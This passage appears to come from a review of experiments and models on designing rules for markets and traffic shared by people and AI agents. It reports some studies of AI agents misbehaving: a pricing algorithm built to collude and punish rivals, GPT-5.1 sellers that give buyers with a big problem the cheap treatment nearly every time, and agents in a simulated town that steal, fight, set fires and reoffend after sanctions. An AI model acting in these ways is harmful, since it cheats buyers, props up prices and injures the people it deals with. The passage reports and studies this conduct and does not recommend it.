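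Ezaki and colleagues first ran the game with 240 people in groups of 20, for 40 rounds. Half of the groups saw the previous round's travel times and averaged 62.0 minutes. The other half saw the tip and warning and averaged 61.8 minutes. Twenty drivers choosing by coin toss would also average 62.0, so people didn't need to coordinate to get these results. Under either message, about half of them on average took the road that had been emptier in the previous round. Throughout the session, some people nearly always took that road and others nearly always avoided it. These differences may have kept the roads balanced, but the experiment didn't isolate their effect.

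Another 240 people then played in 24 mixed groups, all of which saw the tip and warning. The table includes the earlier groups for comparison.

| Agents among 20 drivers | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Whole group | People taking the previously emptier road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 | – | 61.8 | 51% |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 65% |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 | 83% |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 | 91% |
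| 20 | – | 96 | 96 | – |

In the groups with 15 agents, people took the emptier road 62% of the time in the first few rounds and 95% of the time in the last ten. The agents took it at most 2% of the time on average, regardless of how many agents were in the group.

With five agents stuck on one road, an even split requires 10 of the 15 people (67%) to take the other. The people came very close to that, so the agents' rigidity didn't lengthen anyone's trip. With 15 agents on one road, the five people can't balance the traffic even if they all take the other road. That is still their best option, and it gives them a 40-minute trip while the agents' trip takes 80 minutes. An agent that joined them would have had a 44-minute trip.

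The agents also benefited when people adapted. Their trips averaged 80 minutes in these groups, compared with 96 in groups with only agents. Agents that don't learn can therefore do quite well if enough people adjust to them.

The average trip takes about 62 minutes whether a group has no agents or ten, so the group average doesn't show that agents in the second case spend nine minutes longer on the road than people do. Testing people and agents separately would also mislead a designer, by overestimating trip times in mixed groups. If both had behaved in mixed groups as they did among their own kind, the average trip would have been about 68 minutes with ten agents and 80 with 15, but the actual averages were 62 and 71.

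People managed this without knowing how many of the drivers were AI agents, though they knew that some were. When agents made up 25%, 50% and 75% of the group, people's average guesses afterwards were 63%, 67% and 69%. A simple habit of changing roads mainly after slow trips was enough. In the mixed groups, people changed roads after 73% of slow trips and 22% of fast ones. In all-human groups with the same message, where the emptier road kept changing, the figures were 47% and 43%.

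### Other models, reasoning and cause

The researchers repeated the all-agent game with other models and settings. The table gives average trips in minutes over five runs of each.

| Model | Tip only | Tip plus warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65.2 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 66.9 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 | 78.4 |
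| GPT-6 Luna, default reasoning | 92.4 | 89.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 | 83.3 |

Reasoning greatly weakened the warning's effect on GPT-5.4 mini. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning at its default level, got stuck on one road even without the warning. Claude and Gemini did badly with the tip alone, and the warning made them only slightly worse. The warning's large effect is therefore specific to certain models, but the tendency to avoid the recommended road is more general. The mixed groups used only GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, and people might have less to gain alongside other agents.

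The wording of the warning also affected travel times. A stronger warning raised the average trip to nearly 100 minutes, while one of two paraphrases lowered it to 83. Warning only some of the agents could help. When 12 of the 50 received the warning and the rest saw the previous day's travel times, trips averaged 63.5 minutes, because the warned agents avoided the road that most of the others preferred.

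We can't be sure that the number of agents caused the differences between mixed groups, because the researchers didn't assign it purely at random. They filled the groups that needed the most people first, so the number of agents varied with when participants arrived. They also authorised some of the later sessions after seeing earlier results. Their main test gives a p-value of 0.004 for the rise in imbalance with the number of agents, but it treats eight sets of three groups as independent, even though some sets shared recruitment sessions. Accounting for this overlap leaves so few independent units that the test couldn't reach the usual 5% threshold whatever the data.

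The main pattern doesn't depend much on that test. All eight groups with 15 agents split more unevenly than any group with fewer agents, and the split is bound to be uneven when 15 of 20 drivers keep choosing the same road. The comparison between people and agents is weaker because only the agents' instructions asked them to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess one another.

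### Agents that react without learning

Other experiments have found similar behaviour, though with people and agents in separate groups. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, by Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), each member of a group picks a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. Members can't communicate. After each round, the group learns either whether its total was too high or too low, or the exact size of its error. The researchers compared how several language models played with earlier data on people, in groups of 2 to 17.

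People got better with practice. They played five games with each kind of feedback, and from one game to the next they needed 0.9 fewer rounds when they were told only the direction of the error and 0.6 fewer when they were told its size. Most of the language-model groups showed no clear improvement, and one model got worse. The agents could see the results of every earlier round and game, so a lack of information doesn't explain why most groups didn't clearly improve.

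The agents also corrected too much. When a group's total was off by 50, people typically corrected by a combined 38 or so, and agents by about 69. If each group kept correcting in that proportion, people's error would shrink from 50 to 12 and then 3, while the agents would overshoot the target by 19 and then miss by 7 on the original side. Some groups did far worse than that. With exact feedback, groups of four or more Llama 3.3 agents using the basic prompt never hit the target within the 15 rounds allowed.

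In groups of 10 or more with exact feedback, 19% of people kept the same number for an entire game, which helped solve this problem because fewer people were adjusting at once. No agent did this. Groups that combined different models did no better, so variety among models may not be enough to stop agents from overreacting.

The best model did outperform people in groups of two or three that were told only the direction of the error, needing 6.7 rounds where people needed 9.3. The models tested are also fairly old, and Maini and colleagues got a different model to change its number less often by training it further. But that training took place before the games, so the agent still wasn't learning from its partners.

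*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft, reports a similar result in a game about contributing to a shared fund. Each of four players gets 20 tokens a round, and every token paid into the fund returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing costs the individual but benefits the group. People usually start by giving about half their tokens and give less as the rounds go on, but contributions by agents based on Qwen 2.5 models stayed flat or rose. A designer who used such agents to test a scheme for encouraging contributions could easily conclude that it had prevented a decline, when the agents' contributions would not have declined without it.

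### Handing prices to an algorithm

Nobody in the road game had chosen an agent to drive for them. Delegation, in which a person hands decisions to an automated agent, gives people another choice to learn about. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) studied delegation in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, with 300 participants who played sellers in pairs. Sellers charged whole-number prices from 0 to 5 and had no costs. Sixty computerised customers bought from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if prices were equal, but wouldn't pay more than 4. Participants played five games with changing partners, and each game had a 95% chance of continuing after every round.

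One group of 100 set all prices themselves. Another 100 could hand their pricing to an algorithm for a whole game, and the last 100 could use the algorithm's prices as recommendations and override them.

The researchers had trained the algorithm by reinforcement learning and then frozen it. It charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 in the previous round, or if both charged 1. Otherwise it charges 1, which punishes a rival for undercutting. Two copies collude by starting at 4, the highest price customers will pay, and staying there, and each earns 120 a round.

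People often used the algorithm, but prices didn't stay high. In the first game, the average market price was about 2.5 without the algorithm, 3.2 when people could delegate fully and 2.1 when they could get recommendations. By the fifth game, the average was 3.1 without the algorithm, 2.7 with full delegation and 2.2 with recommendations. People without the algorithm had learned to keep prices up, and buyers were now better off in the markets where a colluding algorithm was available.

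Under full delegation, the sellers who kept manual control caused much of the loss in earnings. Some of them charged 3 while the algorithm charged 4, took all the customers and earned 180. In the next round, both sides charged 1 and earned 30 each, which brought the algorithm back to 4. The manual seller could then undercut it again. This cycle earns the manual seller 105 a round on average and the algorithm's user 15. If the manual seller had charged 4 every round, both would have earned 120, so the cycle costs the manual seller 15 a round and the algorithm's user 105.

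Normann and colleagues found this cycle in 44 of 127 markets that paired a manual seller with the algorithm. The algorithm's users earned 21 a round in those markets and 90 in the others. Everyone had practised against the algorithm and seen figures showing that collusion paid, so the researchers think manual sellers wanted to outdo their opponents. But they also cite an experiment in which people undermined cooperation with a robot too often, even though no other person's earnings were at stake. Poor judgement may therefore explain part of the behaviour.

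Delegating still earned more on average than pricing manually. Against an opponent who used the algorithm, delegating earned 120 and manual pricing earned 95. Against a manual opponent, delegating earned 57 and manual pricing earned 50. Yet fewer people delegated as the games went on, perhaps because they remembered being undercut. These averages may overstate what a particular person would gain by delegating, because participants chose whether to delegate. Even in the first game, pairs of sellers who had both declined the algorithm charged less than pairs who had never been offered it, so the people who declined may have been more competitive from the start.

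About 82% of participants used the algorithm when they could override it, compared with 53% when they couldn't, but overriding caused a different problem. The algorithm recommends 4 again only after both sellers have charged 1. When it recommended 1, participants charged more in roughly a third or more of cases. They may have been trying to raise prices, but their overrides prolonged the punishment and prevented prices from rising.

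In Brown and MacKay's model of coercive pricing, a fixed rule could push up a rival's price because the rival cared only about its own profit. Many people in this experiment gave up profit to undercut the algorithm, so a fixed rule did less to raise their prices. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. In its model, a very small number of people who switch to simple pricing strategies can break up collusion among AI agents. But prices can stay high if the agents can adapt to which people have switched.

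### When both sellers use fixed rules

Hillenbrand and colleagues removed the choice between manual and automated pricing. All 966 participants used a dashboard to build the kind of fixed algorithm described in the first section. Each of the 483 pairs played five games. The algorithms reacted throughout each game, but participants could revise them only between games, which gave them four chances to learn from the results.

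When the researchers gave sellers a plain dashboard, the average market price was 3.4 on a scale from 2 to 10. Adding a short message that warned against price wars and encouraged long-run profit raised it to 4.1. It reached 5.3 when the dashboard also offered a one-click "tit-for-tat" rule, which matches the competitor's price, and explained that both sellers would profit if both used it with a starting price of 10. Access to an AI adviser made no clear difference, with or without the warning.

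People evidently respond to messages about what others might do. In the road game, the warning barely changed average behaviour, perhaps because the effects of people following the tip and people avoiding it offset each other. But sellers who heed a warning about price wars all have reason to raise their prices. The differences between dashboards lasted, as prices showed no trend from the first game to the fifth under any version.

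A message has less effect if only one seller sees it. The researchers took the rules that people had built for their first game and replayed them against rules from the plain dashboard. In these replays, the tit-for-tat version raised prices by 0.63, compared with 1.85 in the actual pairs over all five games. A platform that tests a new dashboard on a few sellers could therefore underestimate how much prices would rise if every seller had it.

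The researchers also let language models build the algorithms and revise them after each game. Llama 3.3 produced lower prices than people did with the plain dashboard. In a separate set of games, pairs of models with reasoning switched on set prices averaging 5.2, about as high as people did with the one-click rule. The models played only against other models, so we don't know whether sellers with human-designed rules would go along with those prices or undercut them, as people did in the delegation study.

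### A model in which people copy fixed agents

Agents that never change could in principle pull people towards better behaviour. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) explores this with a model of the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a receiver a share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the receiver rejects the offer. Proposers offer either half or a tenth, and receivers either insist on half or accept a tenth.

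The model has 100 simulated people in each role. They tend to copy whoever earns more in the same role, including AI agents, while the agents keep their strategies. When this tendency is very strong, AI proposers that always offer half have no effect. As long as most receivers accept offers of a tenth, a proposer who offers a tenth keeps 0.9 and one who offers half keeps 0.5, so nobody copies the fair agents.

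Strict AI receivers work better because they reject low offers, which makes stinginess less profitable. About 58 of them are enough to make fair offers the norm. Only about eight AI proposers are needed if they offer half to receivers who insist on it and a tenth to everyone else, because people then earn more by insisting. That result assumes that the agents know in advance what each receiver will accept, and it depends more on the size of the offers than the results for unconditional agents do.

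No people took part, so these numbers are predictions about imitators who copy whatever earns more. Real people may behave differently. In the delegation study, manual sellers in about a third of the mixed markets repeatedly undercut an algorithm that also enforced strictly, even though undercutting it was unprofitable.

### Who learned, who knew and who paid?

The three experiments that put people and programs in the same game or market differ in ways that affect how widely their results apply.

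| Experiment | Could the agents learn during play? | What people knew | Who received an agent's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road game | No | Some drivers were AI agents, but not how many | Nobody |
| Delegated pricing | No | How the algorithm had performed, but not whether the opponent was using it | The person who delegated |
| Rule-based pricing | No, but owners could revise them between games | Both sellers used programs | The person who built the program |

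None of these agents learned while playing. The agent in the cursor experiment did keep adapting, but it and the computer opponent in the speed-bump experiment were simple programs. The first section's example, in which automated users learn within days and people take months, therefore remains untested with current AI agents. In the road game, people were the faster learners.

Knowing more about the agents doesn't seem to have been essential. People in the road game badly misjudged the number of agents but still found the right road, because they saw their own travel time after every round. Individual investors in Canada lacked such clear feedback because random variation hid the fall in their returns.

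Who is harmed by an agent's mistakes probably matters more. In the road game, a person who averaged 43.5 minutes earned a bonus of about £1.41, and one who averaged 62 minutes earned £0.95. Nobody lost money when an agent sat in traffic. If agents drove for real commuters, the people who had delegated would sit through the 80-minute trips. Other drivers might then be somewhat reluctant to benefit by delaying them, though the manual sellers who undercut the algorithm showed little reluctance.

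Unlike the agents, those commuters could also change an agent's instructions or stop using it. Participants in the delegation study had that choice before every game. Full delegation became less common over the five games, even though the algorithm never changed.

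## Can a policy tuned on artificial agents be applied to people?

So far, artificial agents have mostly been participants that a designer has to deal with, but they can also serve as test subjects. No government can try dozens of income taxes on its citizens and wait years for each result, but a simulation can run thousands of tax years before a real tax is imposed. The results are useful only if the simulated taxpayers respond to taxes roughly as people would.

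### The AI Economist

The best-known attempt is *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), which simulated four workers who gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. Some earn more per house than others. A planner sets the tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each tax year, and the workers get equal shares of the revenue.

The system has two learning loops. In the inner loop, the workers find out by trial and error how to earn the most for the least labour under the current taxes. In the outer loop, the planner adjusts the taxes to increase

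equality × productivity

where productivity is total income and equality is 1 minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. One loop sits inside the other in principle, but in practice both learn simultaneously, and each keeps changing the problem that the other has to solve. To keep the learning stable, the researchers first trained the workers without taxes, then gradually raised the highest rate the planner could set from 10% to 100%.

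Compared with no taxes, the planner's policy raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, so the product of the two rose by about 31%. That product was also 16% higher than under the Saez formula, a standard result in tax theory for calculating rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people respond to tax. The policy achieved this even though some workers had learned to cut their tax bills by alternating between high-income and low-income years.

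Zheng and colleagues then tested the taxes on US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One batch had 58 participants and another had 57. They played in groups of four, with one five-minute game under each of four tax systems, and earned a bonus based on their after-tax income and their labour.

People needed simpler rules. The researchers removed trading because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough. Moving and gathering no longer required any labour, while building a house required 50% more. People also produced less than the trained agents, so the researchers cut the income brackets to a third of their original size so that the higher tax rates would still apply.

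The learned taxes did about as well as the Saez formula on the product of equality and productivity, and the only alternative they beat by a statistically significant margin was having no taxes. On another measure that gives more weight to people with less money, they did significantly better than all three alternatives. Each of these results comes from only one of the two batches.

The policy that achieved the 16% gain in simulation was never tested on people. Under that policy, the planner could change the taxes every year as the economy developed, whereas people faced one fixed schedule. In simulation, the fixed schedule had only matched the Saez formula, and it did roughly the same with people. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the 16% gain would carry over.

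The researchers also excluded 14 of the 125 games because total income was below 1,000 coins. They wanted to remove games with bad connections or inactive players. But total income is part of the score, so they might also have removed games in which a tax had discouraged people from working.

People's behaviour differed from the simulation more than their scores did. Some blocked others from reaching resources or trapped them in corners, which the trained agents didn't do. Zheng and colleagues think the lack of trading was partly responsible, because agents that can trade may profit from what others gather. If so, removing trading to make the game playable for people also changed how they behaved.

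### What the later versions added

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the original study, reports gains over the Saez formula of 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. It reports no test with people and describes the results as a first step that isn't ready for real-world use. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up to the original study, presents its work as a proof of concept and doesn't endorse using the learned policies in real policymaking.

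They also argue that their method avoids the Lucas critique, because the workers adapt to each new policy instead of repeating old behaviour. The simulated workers do adapt, but a designer who applies the policy to people still has to assume that people would adapt in the same way.

They trained planners in six versions of the simulated economy, with two goals in each. Repeated runs in the same setting produced similar taxes, but taxes from different settings typically differed almost four times as much. In one version, for example, the pattern of tax rates depended on whether the two most skilled workers could reach both wood and stone. Different taxes can sometimes work equally well, but if the learned policy depends on details like these, a designer can't assume it would suit a real economy.

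### Training on imitations of people

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, involved people much earlier in the process. Like the shared-fund game in the previous section, their game has four players and a fund that grows by 60%, but players may start each round with different amounts. One player gets 10 coins, and the other three each get the same amount, between 2 and 10. A redistribution rule determines how the players share the fund.

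The researchers used about 4,000 records from earlier games to train neural networks that imitated how people played and voted. A learning program then looked for the rule that would win the most votes from these imitations. The researchers tested the rule on new people, added their data and repeated the process.

In the main experiment, 2,508 people played ten rounds under each of two rules and then voted for the one they wanted to play again. The learned rule won 66% of the votes against equal shares and 61% against a rule that gave players back their own contributions plus 60%. It won 55% against a third rule, which rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they had contributed. The learned rule was similar to this third rule but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. When starting amounts were most unequal, voters had no clear preference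 between these two rules.

Koster and colleagues also trained a second rule in the same way, except that its simulated players learned to maximise their own earnings. Another 736 people tried both rules. When everyone started with the same number of coins, the votes split almost evenly. When one player started richer, 60% of voters preferred the rule trained on imitations of people.

The rule trained on self-interested artificial players paid mostly the three poorer players. When people played under it, those who started richer soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. If one player has 10 coins and the others have 2 each, the fund can grow to 25.6 coins, but only to 9.6 if the richest player gives nothing. Even among the poorer players, about 56% voted against the rule that was supposed to favour them.

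This is strong evidence that the choice of simulated population matters, because the two training methods differed in nothing else. But imitating people requires records of people playing much the same game, which the designer of a completely new tax wouldn't have. Winning votes is also a different goal from improving welfare. As Koster and colleagues acknowledge, a majority may choose a rule that harms a minority.

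### Language models as taxpayers

Language models might get around the lack of records, because they can play a teacher or an entrepreneur without data on how real ones responded to earlier taxes. In *LLM Economist*, the workers are 100 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. Each gets a description of a person and an earning ability drawn from US census data, then chooses how many hours to work. Each tax year lasts long enough for the workers to stop adjusting their hours, and then a planner running on the same model proposes new tax rates.

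With seven tax brackets, the planner's rates produced 93% more welfare than US federal rates. The researchers then tried small changes to the planner's rates and found a schedule that produced 114% more. The planner therefore hadn't found the best policy even for its own simulated workers.

The study reports no test with people. The census data make the workers' earnings realistic at 40 hours a week, but not their responses to tax. One entrepreneur's description, for example, includes a strong dislike of higher taxes. If that agent reacts badly to a tax rise, it may just be following its description. The welfare measure also includes a penalty for dissatisfaction that can halve a worker's score for the year. Some of the 93% gain may therefore reflect attitudes already in the descriptions.

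### The same market with people and language models

Running the same game with both populations is a better check. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, studied 936 students in markets where sellers know more than buyers, as when a mechanic tells you which repair your car needs. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran almost the same experiment with GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025.

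Each market has four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer has a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. Solving it is worth 10 to the buyer. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. A seller can cheat by giving the cheap treatment to someone with a big problem, or by charging for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one.

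The studies compare three rules:

- Liability requires sellers to solve the buyer's problem.
- Verifiability requires them to charge for the treatment they actually gave.
- Reputation lets buyers recognise sellers they have dealt with before.

In theory, verifiability should work as well as liability if everyone is rational and self-interested. A seller who charges 4 more for the expensive treatment, which also costs 4 more to provide, makes the same profit on either treatment and has no reason to cheat. Rational buyers would look for such prices. But when Dulleck and colleagues matched each buyer with a single seller, only about 4% of price lists under verifiability had this form. Liability raised efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the market achieved, from 18% to 84%, while efficiency under verifiability was 16%. A designer who had tested both rules on perfectly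 rational agents would have thought them equally good.

Liability also worked with GPT-5.1, although Erlei and Meub tested it only in markets that lasted one round. They gave the sellers four sets of instructions. Without liability, buyers stayed away in five of the eight combinations of instructions and rules, but with liability they always took part. However, sellers with no stated goal charged about 8 under liability, which left buyers with a gain of 2. In the human markets with liability and competing sellers, the average price was 5.42 and buyers gained 4.56. The difference might shrink over more rounds, since prices fell quickly in the longer GPT-5.1 markets.

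The other two rules affected cheating differently in the two populations. The table shows how often buyers with a big problem got the cheap treatment in 16-round markets with competing sellers.

| Rule | People | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% | 2% |
| Reputation | 64% | 87% | 5% |
| Verifiability | 53% | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 36% | 99% | 2% |

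People cheated half as often with both rules as with neither, while GPT-5.1 sellers with no stated goal hardly changed. The buyers' behaviour may partly explain this difference. In the human markets without liability, competition or reputation, buyers traded again in the next round 57% of the time after good treatment, but only 32% after the wrong treatment. GPT-5.1 buyers kept buying as long as prices were low enough. When sellers were told to maximise their own earnings, buyers who could recognise them still earned only about half what they would have earned by staying out of the market.

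Erlei and Meub also report that verifiability and reputation often had the opposite effect on efficiency from the one seen in people. With competing human sellers, efficiency was 13% without verifiability and 34% with it, though Dulleck and colleagues consider verifiability's overall effect minor. With GPT-5.1 sellers given no stated goal, efficiency fell from 47% to 9% with verifiability.

This reversal is probably an accident of the simulation. These sellers almost always gave the cheap treatment, so they solved a buyer's problem only if it was small, which should happen half the time. The published averages allow a check, because a buyer's average profit is

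share who buy × (10 × share of problems solved − price) + share who stay out × 1.6

where 1.6 is what a buyer gets for staying out. Without any rule, 77.2% of buyers bought, the average price was 4.66 and the average profit was 1.61, so sellers must have solved about 63% of the problems. The same calculation gives 40% with verifiability. Buyers couldn't choose their problems, so the rule can't have caused this difference. If half the problems had been small in both cases, efficiency would have been about 25% without the rule and 31% with it.

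Reputation among self-interested GPT-5.1 sellers follows the same pattern. It appears to reduce efficiency from 50% to 19%, but after the same correction, efficiency rises from about 21% to 25%. So the evidence that these rules fail to stop GPT-5.1 sellers from cheating is much stronger than the evidence that they make the market less efficient.

### What has to match

The agents need to have roughly the same goals as people. A designer who tested verifiability only on agents told to be fair would think it unnecessary, while one who tested it on agents with no stated goal would think it had no effect on cheating. Neither conclusion would be right for people. A one-sentence instruction about fairness changed the agents' behaviour far more than either rule did, so the result depends heavily on which instruction the designer chooses.

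Learning speed affects both the policy and its apparent value. *LLM Economist* measures welfare after the workers have settled, which leaves out people's transition cost. Early data from people can also mislead a designer, as in the first section's example. Under the Saez formula, the tax rate on an extra dollar at a given income is

(1 − G) / (1 − G + α × e)

Here G is the weight the designer gives to people who earn more than that income, α depends on how incomes are distributed, and e measures how strongly income responds to tax. Suppose G is 0.5 and α is 1.5. In the 2022 version of the AI Economist, an ordinary statistical estimate of e from simulated data was 0.87, which gives a rate of 28%. If people would eventually respond just as strongly but had made only a tenth of their adjustment when the designer measured e, the designer would get 0.087 and raise the rate to 79%.

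People and agents should also have comparable experience. The planner in the AI Economist dealt with agents that had trained over hundreds of millions of steps. The online workers had played only a practice round or two and then a few five-minute games, and they were still improving. Imitating people doesn't fully solve this problem, because Koster and colleagues' networks learned from people who had played for less than an hour. With equal shares, people's contributions fell over ten rounds, so a rule that suits beginners may not suit the same people a year later.

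Finally, the agents should vary as much as people do. In the human markets where each buyer met a single seller and no rule applied, more than a quarter of sellers gave the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one in every round, while about as many gave the right treatment every time. Reputation can help buyers in such a market find the honest sellers. If every seller is a copy of the same model with the same instructions and they all cheat, buyers have nobody better to switch to, and reputation will look useless in the simulation.

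## Should people and AI agents face separate rules?

In the first section's example, separate rules for people and agents would be a mistake. The two groups differ only in how fast they learn, and if an extra unit does the same harm whoever consumes it, a charge of 1 is right for both. A lower charge for people would leave them permanently consuming too much.

The transition still costs a person about 1,005 and an automated user about 27. The designer could keep the uniform charge and compensate each person with a fixed payment of 1,005. This wouldn't weaken anyone's reason to cut back, because the payment doesn't depend on consumption. But anyone who runs a program could then collect 1,005 by registering it as a person.

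The case for separate rules is stronger when people and AI agents do different amounts of harm or want different things. The rules can then be more precise, but the designer has to check whether each participant is a person or an AI agent, which costs money and reduces privacy. The designer also has to justify charging two participants differently for what looks like the same action.

### Two roads and two kinds of car

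Autonomous cars may be able to drive closer together than human-driven cars, so that each takes up less road. *The Role of Differentiation in Tolling of Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Lazar and Pedarsani, 2021) studies tolls for roads that carry both kinds of car. In its model, the cars differ in how much space they need, but they don't learn, and the results describe equilibria.

Here is one of their examples, converted to minutes. Suppose 1,000 autonomous cars and 500 human-driven cars choose between a long road, which always takes an hour, and a short one. A human-driven car takes up four times as much space, so the short road takes

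20 × (autonomous cars + 4 × human-driven cars) / 1,000 minutes

Without a toll, everybody takes the short road and spends 60 minutes on it. If autonomous cars alone used it, they would need 20 minutes and the average trip would fall to 33.3 minutes.

A uniform toll can't guarantee that split. Suppose everyone who takes the short road pays a toll worth 40 minutes of their time. If only autonomous cars use it, both roads are equally attractive, so nobody has a reason to switch. But the same is true if 250 people use the short road and all the autonomous cars take the long one. Both kinds of driver face the same travel times and toll, so the toll can't determine which kind takes which road.

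| Toll on the short road | Average trip in the worst equilibrium (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0 |
| Worth 40 minutes, for everyone | 53.3 |
| Worth 30 minutes, for everyone | 52.5 |
| Worth 40 minutes for people, slightly less for autonomous cars | 33.3 |

No uniform toll guarantees an average below 52.5 minutes here. A tiny discount for autonomous cars solves the problem because it always gives them slightly more reason than people to take the short road. Lazar and Pedarsani prove that an arbitrarily small difference in tolls is enough on any set of parallel roads where every extra car adds to the delay. Real drivers would probably ignore a one-cent discount, and the proof doesn't cover how long they would take to react to a larger one.

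In this example, nobody is worse off than they would be without a toll. Human drivers still take an hour and pay nothing, while owners of autonomous cars save 40 minutes and pay a toll slightly below what that time is worth to them. Even so, human drivers might resent a toll that keeps them off the short road.

For general road networks, Lazar and Pedarsani charge each car a toll based on the delay it adds for everyone in the best possible traffic pattern. On the short road, the toll is equivalent to 80 minutes for a human-driven car and 20 for an autonomous one. They acknowledge that the people who pay the higher toll may also be poorer.

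Uniform tolls work less well the more the cars differ. *Optimal Tolling for Heterogeneous Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2019) gives an example in which the best uniform toll can leave traffic arbitrarily worse than the best routing. But separate tolls don't guarantee a good result either. If the designer keeps charging each car for the delay it currently causes, much like the externality updates described earlier, traffic can settle into a pattern that makes total travel time longer than necessary. When one type of car takes up four times as much space as the other, total travel time can be a third higher than it needs to be.

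Another option is to regulate what the autonomous cars try to achieve, which wouldn't require people to learn a new toll. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) models autonomous cars that minimise everyone's total travel time instead of their own. Adding such cars can improve traffic, make it worse or leave it unchanged, depending on the conditions.

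### What a single price costs a seller

A uniform rule also seems to lose a lot of revenue in sales. *Revenue Guarantee of Anonymous Pricing for Mixed Bidders* considers a seller who posts one price for an item and sells it to the first buyer willing to pay. The buyers can be manual bidders, autobidders like those in the advertising auctions, or something in between. If the best possible selling rule would earn $100, the best single price earns at least $36.79, and in some cases no more than about $38.

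The seller loses this revenue because buyers value the item differently and all face one price, not because manual bidders and autobidders are mixed. Earlier research had found the same guarantee, and the same bad cases, for markets with only manual bidders. The paper proves that, at any fixed price, an autobidder buys exactly as often as some manual bidder with different values would, so adding autobidders doesn't change the guarantee.

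For example, suppose an ad is equally likely to be worth anything from $62.50 to $100 and costs $83.33. A manual bidder buys it when it is worth at least its price, which is 44% of the time. An autobidder that only has to break even on average buys whenever the ad is worth at least $66.67, or 89% of the time. The seller receives $83.33 per sale from either kind of bidder and doesn't need to know which kind is buying.

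The seller can also learn a good price from repeated sales without knowing anyone's type. The guaranteed limit on the average shortfall from this learning shrinks with the cube root of the number of sales, so it falls to a tenth with a thousand times as many sales.

An auction can earn less than the single price. With two such autobidders, a fixed price of $83.33 earns an average of $82.30 per ad. A first-price auction with the same minimum bid earns $81.95, because the autobidders use up some of the slack in their targets by outbidding each other.

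The case for separate rules is much stronger for the roads than for the single price. On the roads, the total depends on which kind of car goes where, and a uniform toll can't control that. A seller with one item, by contrast, gets the same payment from either kind of buyer.

### Can a designer tell who is who?

Financial regulators have the most experience with labelling automated participants. Germany's 2013 law on high-frequency trading made traders flag orders generated by algorithms, as BaFin (2013), the country's financial regulator, explained. The duty applied from April 2014, according to Xetra's *Änderung der Börsenordnung für die Frankfurter Wertpapierbörse bezüglich der Kennzeichnung von Algorithmen* (2013), a circular to members of the Frankfurt Stock Exchange. Each algorithm needed its own label, which covered the whole automated path to a decision and had to stay the same until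 a change to the algorithm produced new trading behaviour.

In Markets Media's *German Regulator Warns on Algo Tagging*, an official from the exchange supervisor in Hesse, the state that includes Frankfurt, admitted that the supervisor had underestimated the difficulties of tagging algorithms and that the quality of surveillance had suffered.

The EU adopted a similar rule. Article 48 of MiFID II, its main law on securities trading, requires exchanges to be able to identify algorithmic orders, the algorithms behind them and the people who initiated them. Regulators can request this information.

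Labels such as "algorithmic" don't separate people from programs in the way separate rules would require. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, counts an order as algorithmic if a program sets any part of it, such as timing, price or size, even if a trader approves every order by hand. But if a program only points out an opportunity and the trader does the rest, the order isn't algorithmic.

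An individual's order may count as algorithmic because the broker's software splits it into smaller pieces. ESMA notes that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception. A higher fee for all orders labelled algorithmic would therefore fall on nearly every professional and on some individuals, however fast or slow they are.

Rules for AI agents are less developed outside finance. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) stated that there were not yet legal and policy frameworks for AI models that make deals on people's behalf. Some agents may be identifiable by the channel they use, such as the protocol for agent purchases that OpenAI announced in September 2025. An agent that uses an ordinary web browser is harder to identify.

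An identifier for agents would attach a signature to each action so that others could trace it to a particular agent. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested signed records in a simulated town where agents running on Grok models could steal, fight and set fires. Signing every action without enforcement left crime as high as before. When victims could report crimes from anywhere, the signed record proved 92% of the reports, compared with 42% when victims had to rely on witnesses.

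Being caught didn't stop the agents from reoffending, though. In a study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, the median sanctioned agent committed its next crime one simulated hour later. Blocking harmful actions before they took effect did work, and the system refused 341 of them in 18 runs. So a fine that works on people might not work on agents that don't learn from penalties, and a designer might need to set those agents a hard limit instead. An agent's owner might still respond to the fine. The evidence comes from one family of models, and a single agent whose instructions encouraged crime committed most of the offences. The researchers also helped design the system they tested.

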